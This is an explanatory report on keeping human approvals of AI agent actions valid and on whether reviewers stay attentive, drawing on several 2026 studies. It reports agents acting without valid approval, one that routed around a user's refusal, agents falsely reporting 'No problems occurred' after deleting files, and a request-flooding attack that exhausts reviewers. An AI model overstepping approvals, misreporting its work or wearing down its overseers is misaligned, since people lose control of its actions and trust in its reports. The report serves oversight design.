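The digest check rejects a payment if its account number has changed since the user approved it. It misses some changes that matter because they don't alter the digest, for example if the company blocks vendor A an hour after the approval. It also rejects payments over changes that don't matter, such as a corrected typo in the payment reference.

If a system cancels an approval whenever the circumstances change, it has to ask the user more often, and the user may answer less carefully. If it keeps the approval instead, it may apply an old decision to an action that nobody considered.

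Both approaches have failed in practice or in tests. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about now-fixed flaws in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. In one of these, the user approved running a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, the product ran something the approval had never covered, and nothing had changed since the approval. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each failure is.

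Santos-Grueiro also tested strict cancellation on a simulated ticket system, where each approval was tied to the version number of a whole ticket. Changing a field the agent had never read cancelled the approval. When an agent had approval for two changes to the same ticket, making the first raised the version number and cancelled the approval for the second. In a separate test, tying approvals only to the facts relevant to each action allowed all nine harmless actions that a service-wide counter had blocked. How well this works depends largely on choosing the right facts.

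### The person edits the plan while approving it

Suppose the agent proposes paying vendor A 1,240 euros. The bookkeeper knows that the vendor delivered only half the goods, and changes the amount to 620 before approving. Asking the bookkeeper to approve 620 again would be pointless, but the record should show that the agent proposed 1,240 and the bookkeeper changed it to 620 and approved that amount.

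In Guarded Commits, Bindschaedler and colleagues handle this by storing three digests:

*h*₁ = *H*(*q*),  *h*₂ = *H*(Δ),  *h*₃ = *H*(Δ(*q*))

Here *q* is the proposed call in canonical form, Δ is the edit ("replace amount 1240 with 620"), and Δ(*q*) is the edited call. Before the system writes the record, it applies the edit to the original and confirms that this produces the result. The adapter, which holds the bank credential, then accepts only a call whose digest is *h*₃:

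- A payment of 620 euros runs.
- A payment of 1,240 euros fails, even though its digest is in the record as the original.
- A payment of 600 euros fails too. If the agent deducts a discount after the bookkeeper's decision, it needs a new approval.

The digest *h*₃ alone would protect the payment. The other two let an auditor who has the stored texts repeat the calculation and see what the bookkeeper changed.

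An edit can also affect other steps. The email to the auditor contains summary totals, which are now 620 euros lower. If the bookkeeper had already approved the exact text of that email, the corrected version would need a new approval.

### The agent revises the plan afterwards

A person approves an agent's plan to pay invoice 4711. The agent then finds invoice 4712 in the folder and adds a step to pay it. The new payment needs approval, but it is less clear whether the approval for invoice 4711 should remain valid.

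EffectMatch, the system presented in *Beyond Approved Actions*, ties an approval to one revision of the plan, so a new revision cancels it. This is simple to enforce, but an agent that replans after every result would keep cancelling its own approvals. Guarded Commits instead ties an approval only to the steps that lead to the approved action. Adding a separate payment shouldn't cancel the approval of an existing one, as long as the steps leading to the approved payment stay the same.

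A system could also track what each permission depends on. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes research in which the harness links each permission to the part of the user's instructions that justified it. When the user revises one part, the harness withdraws only the permissions that relied on it. This improved both safety and task completion in tests with three language models on two tasks. The study covered revisions by the user. For revisions by the agent, the harness would need to work out the links itself, because a misled agent could claim that its change affected nothing else.

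### The world changes

If the company blocks vendor A after the approval, the text of the payment call doesn't change. To detect the block, the system has to record the facts the approval relied on, which Santos-Grueiro calls premises, and check them again just before paying.

Those facts must all support the same approval. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a payment based on version 7 of an invoice record. The vendor then corrects the record, creating version 8, and the bookkeeper approves that version but later withdraws the second approval. A check that tests each fact separately might still pass, because the first approval is in force and the withdrawn one names the current version, even though no approval in force covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's design therefore requires a single approval that passes every test.

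The check and the action also have to happen in one indivisible step, or the company could block the vendor between them. This is difficult when one system holds the list of blocked vendors and another makes the payment. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action, and the service that acts uses it up. If the bookkeeper withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires.

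Telling the agent about a change helps, but it is no substitute for the check. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 simulated tasks, with two different changes to each, and instructed them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The models were free to complete the task or stop:

| Model | Completed without valid approval, no signal | Completed without valid approval, after a notice |
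|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 (answered runs only) | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

In many of the runs without a signal, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so these figures don't measure carelessness alone. But when the models had a tool for checking the current status, only GPT used it consistently. Its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2, while Sonnet's fell only from 30 to 22. A notice can also come too late. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice occurred because it had requested the change before the notice could reach it.

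### Approving an outcome

EffectMatch checks what an action changed as well as whether its approval was still valid. For a payment recorded in the company's own database, it works as follows:

1. Before the agent acts, the application states the approved outcome, *A*: the targets, the permitted changes and what must stay the same. Here, the status of invoice 4711 may change from "pending" to "paid", and nothing else may change.
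2. EffectMatch ties *A* to the approver, the current state of the task, the plan revision, the policy, an expiry time and one execution. If the company has blocked vendor A since the approval, the state no longer matches and the agent can't proceed.
3. It marks the approval as used before running anything, so a crash can't make it available again.
4. It runs the command in a database transaction that it can still undo, and records the actual changes, *E*.
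5. If *E* = *A*, it saves the changes. If they differ, or if it can't establish every change, it undoes the transaction.

The database might automatically create a notification whenever an invoice becomes "paid". The agent's command would match the approved one exactly, but *E* would contain the notification as an extra change, so EffectMatch would undo both changes.

The researchers tested EffectMatch on 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks whose approved outcomes they had written in advance. They ran each task three times without faults and three times with each of several deliberate faults, such as a missing change or a wrong value. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones. A simpler system that undid the work only when a tool reported an error saved all 117 wrong results.

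In 27 runs across three database tasks, hidden database rules changed the result while the submitted command stayed the same. A checker that examined only the command accepted all 27 results, and EffectMatch rejected them.

Checking outcomes can also be more lenient than checking calls. In 27 of 36 runs where the researchers duplicated a call, the result still matched the approval, and EffectMatch accepted it. The simpler system rejected 12 of those 27 because the repeated call had caused an error.

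Linking each approval to one execution also mattered. When the researchers removed both this link and the link to the starting state, EffectMatch saved all 45 results whose approvals belonged to a different execution. In another test, removing the single-use rule led to a duplicate effect in all 20 runs. EffectMatch also rejected the changed plans and outdated approvals among a further 80 constructed cases.

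These results show that the mechanism works against faults the researchers chose. They are weaker evidence that a company could easily write the approved outcomes, because the researchers wrote the specifications for the 12 tasks by hand, and a larger test on 206 tasks used the saved result of an earlier correct run as the approved outcome. With live agents, EffectMatch saved the correct result in 51 of 54 runs. The other three succeeded when the researchers repeated them after fixing how a run ended. EffectMatch added little time, typically about a millisecond on local tasks.

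A real bank payment is harder, because EffectMatch can't hold it open for inspection. If EffectMatch controls the only route to the bank, it can build the payment request from the approved outcome and check the result afterwards. If the bank's response is lost, EffectMatch records the outcome as unknown and blocks the steps that depend on it, but it can't recover the money.

### The governing policy changes

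Suppose the bookkeeper approves the payment of 1,240 euros at 11:50. At noon, the company starts requiring the finance director's approval for payments above 1,000 euros, instead of 2,000. The agent is ready to pay at 12:10.

Guarded Commits would let the payment go ahead under the old limit in force when the transaction began. Keeping to one version makes it clear which rules applied, and a reviewer never has to meet a requirement added halfway through. Santos-Grueiro treats a similar case as a security failure because OpenClaw ran a queued action after its policy had become stricter. EffectMatch also ties an approval to the policy.

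The stricter view seems better for a payment that hasn't left the account. The company presumably lowered the limit because it no longer trusted one person with sums that large, and that reason also applies to a payment approved ten minutes earlier. But if every edit to the policy cancelled every approval, correcting a sentence about travel expenses would send all pending payments back for review. The harness could avoid this by checking each pending payment against the new policy and asking for approval again only if that policy requires more than the approval already given. The record should keep the old version of the policy, because it explains why the bookkeeper was allowed to approve the payment.

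### A retry or restart repeats the action

A user approves a payment and the bank makes it, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent doesn't know whether the payment succeeded, so it requests it again. The harness would refuse the used approval, but it might treat the new request as a separate one and issue a fresh approval based on the user's original click. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay.

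They tested how often agents make such requests, using three families of models, 282 high-risk actions and four kinds of uncertain outcome. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. Every run included one of these problems, so the figures don't measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use.

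Their system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record for each combination of an action and a user's confirmation. The record sets a budget *b*, the number of times the action may run, and enforces three limits:

*N*(issued) ≤ *b*,  *N*(started) ≤ *b*,  *N*(completed) ≤ *b*

The first count covers the execution rights issued under the confirmation, the second covers the executions that the system allows to begin, and the third covers the actual effects of those executions. For one payment, *b* = 1. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, CapLease returns the existing record instead of creating a new right. The company can still pay vendor A the same amount next month, because the user will give a new confirmation.

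CapLease can limit only what it starts. Like Guarded Commits, it retries with the same identifier and relies on the bank to recognise a repeated order. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software in 12,000 tests with a receiving service that recognised repeats and found no duplicate effects, but duplicates occurred with a service that didn't. An ordinary server that kept the same permanent records protected just as well, so the benefit comes from the records and not from any special form of approval.

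These records need to be kept outside the agent's conversation history. Shah and Kathrotia point out that when a harness returns an agent to an earlier state, it may remove recent steps from that history, including any evidence that an approval had been used.

The system must also recognise a repeated action when the agent writes it differently. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share of pairs not recognised as equivalent from 13.9% to 0.9%. With these rules, none of another 324 pairs, whose calls had different effects, were wrongly treated as equivalent.

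### How code review handles new changes

Software teams have faced this problem for years. On GitHub, a platform for hosting code, a developer submits changes as a pull request and a reviewer approves it. The developer may add more changes after the approval, before merging the pull request into the project.

Project owners can have GitHub dismiss existing approvals when new changes arrive. GitHub's *About protected branches* calls this the safer option for anyone worried about "hijacked" pull requests, in which someone adds unapproved content after approval. Owners can also require someone other than the person who made the latest changes to approve them. The open-source security group OpenSSF recommends dismissal in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, because an attacker could otherwise insert dangerous code just before the merge.

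An approval can become outdated even if nobody edits the pull request. A pull request's merge base is the closest common ancestor of the proposed version and the version it will join, and a different merge base can change what the pull request contributes. In *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub announced that a change of merge base could also require new approval, but that approvals would remain in most cases where the change introduced nothing new. The same update stopped approvals from different pull requests from being combined, which had allowed people to merge into a protected version of a project without an approved pull request.

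A GitHub approval may cover less than an agent's action needs. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it is tied to the state of the code but not to a fixed copy of the evidence the reviewer saw, the policy version or the steps that led to the merge. It also doesn't cover what the code does later, so a reviewer who accepts a change to the company's payment script hasn't approved each payment the script will make.

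### When an earlier decision can be reused

Instead of asking again, a system can apply a decision the person has already made in a matching case. Guarded Commits allows this if three conditions hold:

1. The policy version is the same.
2. The new context is equivalent to the old one, meaning that both have the same canonical form.
3. The earlier reviewer's credentials still meet the current requirement.

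The system then writes a new record for the new action and links it to the earlier decision. That decision must have come directly from a person or from an automatic rule that the policy permits. It can't be a reuse of another decision, because small differences could then accumulate over a chain of reused decisions.

Bindschaedler and colleagues applied the idea to past reviews from their three datasets and compared the reused decisions with what people had actually decided:

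| | Code written by agents | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had to match, besides the policy | Project, code change and test results | Source passage and language pair | Preceding text and prompt template |
| Reviews avoided by reuse | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, as a share of all cases | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews avoided by reuse plus automatic rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
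| Disagreement with those rules, as a share of all cases | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |

Reusing decisions avoided most reviews of writing suggestions, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the person's actual choice. For translations, about a third differed before the automatic rules were added. Not all of these differences were mistakes, but the matching conditions for both datasets did not include the draft or suggestion under review. Someone who accepts one suggestion after a sentence may reasonably reject another in the same place.

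The datasets didn't record reviewers' credentials, so the researchers couldn't apply the third condition to real data. The number of avoided reviews therefore reflects how often similar contexts recurred, and the full test might allow less reuse.

In the invoice task, the agent could pay the same bill twice if the definition of "equivalent" ignored the invoice number, or pay a stranger if it ignored the account number. If the definition included both, last month's approval would almost never match this month's payment, and reusing approvals would save little work. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open how to safely match contexts that aren't identical.

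### Whether a free-text plan can be bound

A digest can identify the text of a plan but is a poor guide to its meaning. If the agent changes "pay invoice 4711" to "settle invoice 4711", the digest changes although the meaning doesn't. If the step is "settle the supplier invoices", the digest could stay the same while the agent pays any new invoices that arrive in the folder.

The alternative is to bind something more concrete that the harness derives from the plan. Each choice has its own weakness:

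| The approval is tied to | A harmless change that would cancel it | A harmful action it could still permit |
|---|---|---|
| The plan's text | "Pay" becomes "settle" | Paying invoice 4711 into a stranger's account |
| The exact calls | The agent corrects a typo in the payment reference | Paying vendor A after the company has blocked it |
| Permissions derived from the plan | The amount rises one cent above the limit | Any bad payment within the limits |
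| The approved outcome | The database adds a harmless log entry | A change outside the systems that the harness observes |

The agent often can't specify the exact calls until it has read the invoice, but permissions can be ready earlier. The plan's second step could become a permission to make one payment of at most 1,240 euros for invoice 4711 to vendor A's registered account.

Permissions also give a clearer test of whether a revision needs approval. Shah and Kathrotia describe Progent, a system in which a language model drafts rules about tools and their arguments and ordinary software enforces them. If *P* is the set of calls that the old rules allow and *P*′ the set that the new rules allow, the revision needs approval when *P*′ ⊄ *P*, meaning that the new rules allow a call that the old rules don't. The agent could reword the plan or give up a permission without interrupting the user,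 but it would need approval to add a second payment.

This protects the user only if the permissions match what they understood the plan to mean. If a model translates "settle the supplier invoices" into permission to pay anyone, no later check will catch the mistake, so the user needs to approve the permissions as well as the text.

Some restrictions are hard to translate into software checks. For "email the auditor summary totals only", software can fix the recipient and forbid attachments, but a person or a model has to read the message to tell whether it contains only totals. The safest approval for that step is probably tied to the finished email, so the user can give it only after the agent has written the email.

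## Whether people keep reviewing carefully when requests are frequent

If the harness prompts the bookkeeper whenever an amount, a plan or a policy changes, the bookkeeper will see many prompts, nearly all for payments with nothing wrong. The protection then depends on whether the bookkeeper keeps reading each prompt carefully.

### Why attention declines

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that recurs without consequence. When a prompt looks the same every time and the user always answers "allow", clicking it becomes routine. Researchers described this in other settings long before there were agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2010 study in which people accepted consent dialogs without weighing them if the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study in which few people noticed or understood the permission screens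 shown when they installed software. It also cites 2013 work that found the effect of a security warning depends heavily on its design, so habituation needn't be equally strong everywhere.

Dangerous requests are also rare, so careful reading seldom finds one. If one prompt in 500 is for a harmful action and a proper check takes 20 seconds, the user spends almost three hours checking for each harmful action they find. Even diligent users may stop checking carefully under those conditions. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 12 regular users of AI tools, describes a similar pattern among people who checked an AI system's work at first and eased off once it kept turning out well.

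Over-reliance on machines, or automation bias, adds to this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more of the work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when it fails. An agent's user is also supposed to guard against the agent while wanting it to finish the task, and these aims can conflict.

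*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?". In the study, 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some of the scenarios. Too many permission prompts can't explain the failure, because participants weren't answering a stream of them.

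Users may also approve a request because it is the quicker way to get on with the work when a refusal may achieve nothing. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still keeping within the boundary.

### What a 97% approval rate can and can't establish

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier put the figure at about 93%. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

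The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. Suppose the user should refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970. Someone who refuses 30 prompts at random catches, on average, only about one of the 30 that should be refused, yet both reviewers approve 97%. If only one prompt in 1,000 should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and a reviewer who approved 97% would look overcautious.

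The change from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may produce fewer requests that people object to. The people who still see prompts may also differ from those who saw them before, since some users have moved to auto mode.

A high approval rate doesn't establish trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A product that learns from its users' clicks may therefore turn a tired user's habit into a permanent permission, for example by offering a standing rule after the tenth identical approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but don't demonstrate, that a similar problem could arise in training. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of good work, they may train agents to write plans that are easy to skim.

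### Anthropic's test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

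The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
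| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also gives a rough estimate of what a person would add to the automated reviewer. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were weakest where a second opinion would have been most useful. This may not hold for a person who reviews only a handful of referred cases, because these testers were answering every prompt in the session.

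Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The decline is large, but the low starting rate seems more important. Testers approved about five out of every six dangerous commands even early in a session, before a long run of prompts could have affected them.

The study also provides weaker evidence about fatigue than it appears to. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people, not a change measured in the same person over time. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, or whose tasks made the agent ask more often. Anthropic doesn't say how the timing of the dangerous prompt was chosen, or how many testers were in the early and late groups. Habituation would be expected to cause a decline,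 but the size of this one could partly reflect which testers had long sessions.

Ordinary users might do better or worse than the testers. The testers were working on an unfamiliar project and would have lost nothing if its database had been deleted. A developer who sees a command that would wipe their own work has much more reason to stop. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and chose the commands. It also didn't report in its announcement how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in this test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' sessions, the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions, so excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the gap.

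People have done better in other experiments. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they decided on every action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. But in those studies, deciding on requests was the whole task, and bad requests were common (seven out of 18 in Yan's and half in the other). Anthropic's testers had coding to do and saw one bad request among many good ones. The difference fits the idea that rarity and a competing task reduce attention, but the studies also used different people, actions and prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor matters.

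### When people do check and still miss the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues studied people who had plenty of time and few interruptions. They had 36 participants complete six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In another two it had a silent defect, so it still passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In the remaining two it had a visible defect, so it failed those checks, and it came with a comment exposing the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

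Participants readily identified the visible defects, which is unsurprising because a failed check kept them from moving on to the next task. They found and fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly found that a redesigned display of an agent's steps raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

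The participants were not idle. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But many of these checks couldn't have exposed the fault:

| How far the participant got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Usable result | 71 |
| Did some further checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
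| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more without a targeted check of this kind, which makes 28.

For example, the code in one task was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge would reveal the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, a bookkeeper who dutifully compares the amount of every payment with the invoice would not notice a changed account number that way.

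Participants in this study reviewed finished work rather than approving actions before they ran. The study also involved only six tasks, so it provides no evidence about how frequent requests affect review. The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of them in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. The study does suggest that removing fatigue would not be enough, because people with minutes to spare for each decision still missed most of the silent defects.

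### A model in which asking more protects less

If people have only so much attention to give, a harness that asks about everything may use it up on harmless actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a simple model. A guard, which is software that scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the others to a person. The person's reliability depends on how many requests they have already had:

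*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *r*(*n*) is the probability that the person catches a dangerous action when it is the *n*th request, and *C* is their capacity. They catch every dangerous action in the first *C* requests. Each request after that lowers the probability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

In an invented example, an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, four of them dangerous, and the bookkeeper has a capacity of 25. The table compares four settings of the guard.

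| Requests sent to the bookkeeper | Dangerous actions among them | Let through by the guard | Expected to be missed by the bookkeeper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | Three | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | Four, at positions 10, 20, 35 and 50 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 | Four, at positions 20, 40, 70 and 100 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

With 50 requests, the bookkeeper is sure to catch the dangerous actions at positions 10 and 20. At position 35, reliability is 1 − 0.02 · 10 = 0.8, and at position 50 it is 0.5, so the expected number of misses is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. With 100 requests, the same four actions come later in the queue, and the bookkeeper is likely to miss the last two. Asking about everything is better than not asking at all but worse than asking about half.

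Turan ran the model on 125 actions by a programming agent, which he had labelled himself. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of the actions to the person and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72% and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when every action was sent. These percentages are high because he chose difficult actions. By his labels, about two-thirds of them needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work.

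These results come from a model, not from data on people. Turan says that he assumed the shape of the decline and that the result follows from this assumption. He also calls the model's reviewer an optimistic case, because real people make mistakes even when they are fresh.

That last point may matter more than he suggests. Suppose the bookkeeper in the example caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, which is a crude version of what Anthropic found. The expected totals for 20, 50 and 100 requests would then be about 3.5, 3.3 and 3.6. Fifty requests is still the best setting, but only slightly, and most of the danger gets through at all three. The capacity model is therefore a good argument against wasting the attention of a reviewer who starts out careful, but changing the number of requests would do little if the reviewer was barely reading to begin with.

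The model also describes an attack in which someone who controls the agent sends many harmless requests before the malicious one. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that referred 88% of routine actions let this attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that referred 26% of them blocked the attack until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. By 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either guard.

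### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

Researchers have tested sending fewer approval requests to people supervising agents, but the results don't establish that this makes reviewers more careful. In Yan's experiment, people approved more overreach by agents when there were fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues measured how much time well-placed checks saved, but not whether people reviewed each one more carefully.

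The better-supported reason for asking less often is that people turn prompts off when they see too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts. These users had no chance to catch a harmful action before it ran, though reports of damage can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

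Choosing which actions should require approval is harder than reducing the number of requests, because people may disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. Still, a company probably has to decide for itself which actions need a person's attention, since no vendor's list will suit everyone.

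Another way to ask less often is to make the dangerous action impossible. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents. The choice of method affected how many problem actions people were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them. If that holds generally, restricting the agent's bank credential will do more good than improving the timing of approval prompts.

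### Rate limits

A harness can cap the number of requests that an agent may raise. The evidence for limiting requests comes from two simulations. One tested Agent Step-Up's limits. In the other, by Turan, referring fewer routine actions gave some protection against floods of requests. Both simulations depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire, and neither involved real reviewers.

A cap on approval requests also needs a rule for requests that exceed it. If the harness lets them run without approval, an attacker only has to reach the cap to avoid review. If it blocks or delays them, a busy but honest agent stops working, and the user may respond by raising the cap.

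### Planted test cases

Mitchell and colleagues propose "canaries", known errors that an organisation places among real requests to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer misses one, the organisation can respond with a break, a change of duties or more training. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each tester a single canary, and it shows that canaries can measure whether people catch errors when approving agents' requests. It didn't test whether canaries improve reviewing, because the testers got no feedback during the session that could have changed their behaviour.

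*Looks Fine to Me* offers some indirect support. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though not more frequent. One participant who had unknowingly failed a task said this made them suspect a trap and look more thoroughly. Practice with the tasks could also explain part of the improvement.

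Any benefit from planting errors may be short-lived. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the result holds, an occasional planted error would keep people alert for only the next few decisions.

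Planted cases also give only a rough estimate of how well an individual reviews. If a bookkeeper catches eight out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The harness must also prevent a planted payment from running, even if the bookkeeper approves it.

### Tracking review time

A harness can easily record how long a prompt was on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when requests become more complex.

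In *Looks Fine to Me*, the time participants spent on a task was a much better guide than their confidence to whether they had dealt with the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that difference must be the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it, so spending more time doesn't necessarily lead to finding more defects. Participants also paused longer while typing in the successful tasks. Eye movements and heart and breathing measurements did not reliably indicate whether a participant had dealt with the defect in an individual task.

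None of these studies tested review time as a safeguard on permission prompts, where the differences would be seconds instead of minutes. A prompt may stay open for a long time because the user is thinking or because they have stepped away. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that records of review time are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. A reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can wait ten seconds and then click without reading. The safest use of review times is probably to average them across a team. A steady fall in that average may be a reason to send people fewer requests.

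### Deliberate friction and breaks

Friction means making reviewers think before they can approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or to answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Research on other AI decision aids found that forcing people to think first can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike such systems, and they don't test any of these measures on agents.

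Li and colleagues come closer, because they studied warnings given to people working with a compromised agent. They conclude that a warning should interrupt the work and be easy to verify. Some warnings backfired and increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because people took them as a sign that the system was protecting them. More than 90% of the participants who perceived the risks said afterwards that the experience had made them more cautious. These self-reports are weak evidence of how they will behave later, given how poorly confidence matched performance in the other studies.

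Breaks and shared shifts make sense if the problem is tiredness, but less so if it is habit, which may persist after a break. Anthropic's figures don't separate the two, and Turan's model has no term for recovery, so it can't be used to work out how long a break should be. A harness that uses breaks should probably count requests as well as hours, because an active agent can make 50 requests long before a shift ends.

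For the invoice company, friction seems most promising where software can check what the bookkeeper enters, instead of relying on the bookkeeper's attention. When a payment goes to an account the company hasn't used before, the harness could require the bookkeeper to type the account number from the supplier's contract instead of pressing "allow". If that number differs from the one in the payment, the harness stops the payment, even if the bookkeeper no longer reads the prompts. A bookkeeper wouldn't put up with doing this forty times a day, so the company would have to reserve it for new accounts.

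## Whether the person can see what the action will do

A bookkeeper can judge only what the approval prompt shows. If it leaves out the account number or hides a second recipient, an attentive bookkeeper will approve the request just as a tired one would. Breaks, planted test cases and shorter queues can improve attention, but they don't add the missing information to the prompt.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

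*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed the command the agent wanted to run but not what the command would do to the user's files.

Some commands are too complicated to read quickly. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. Other commands are easy to read but don't show what they will do. "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show the script.

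The agent's own account may not supply the missing information. Some of the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack recorded the agent's reaction. In 68% of these, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of events. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People post such reports because something has gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often prompts or agents mislead users in ordinary work.

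Software professionals also have trouble seeing what agents do. *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, found that practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could inspect, such as file changes and logs. They were less sure how the agent used data or what it did out of view.

One remedy is to let a command run provisionally and show the user the result. The researchers who collected the 290 reports built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area. The user then sees which files the agent has changed, deleted or renamed, and keeps or discards the changes. Discarding changes can't undo the reading of a password, so YoloFS can prompt the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

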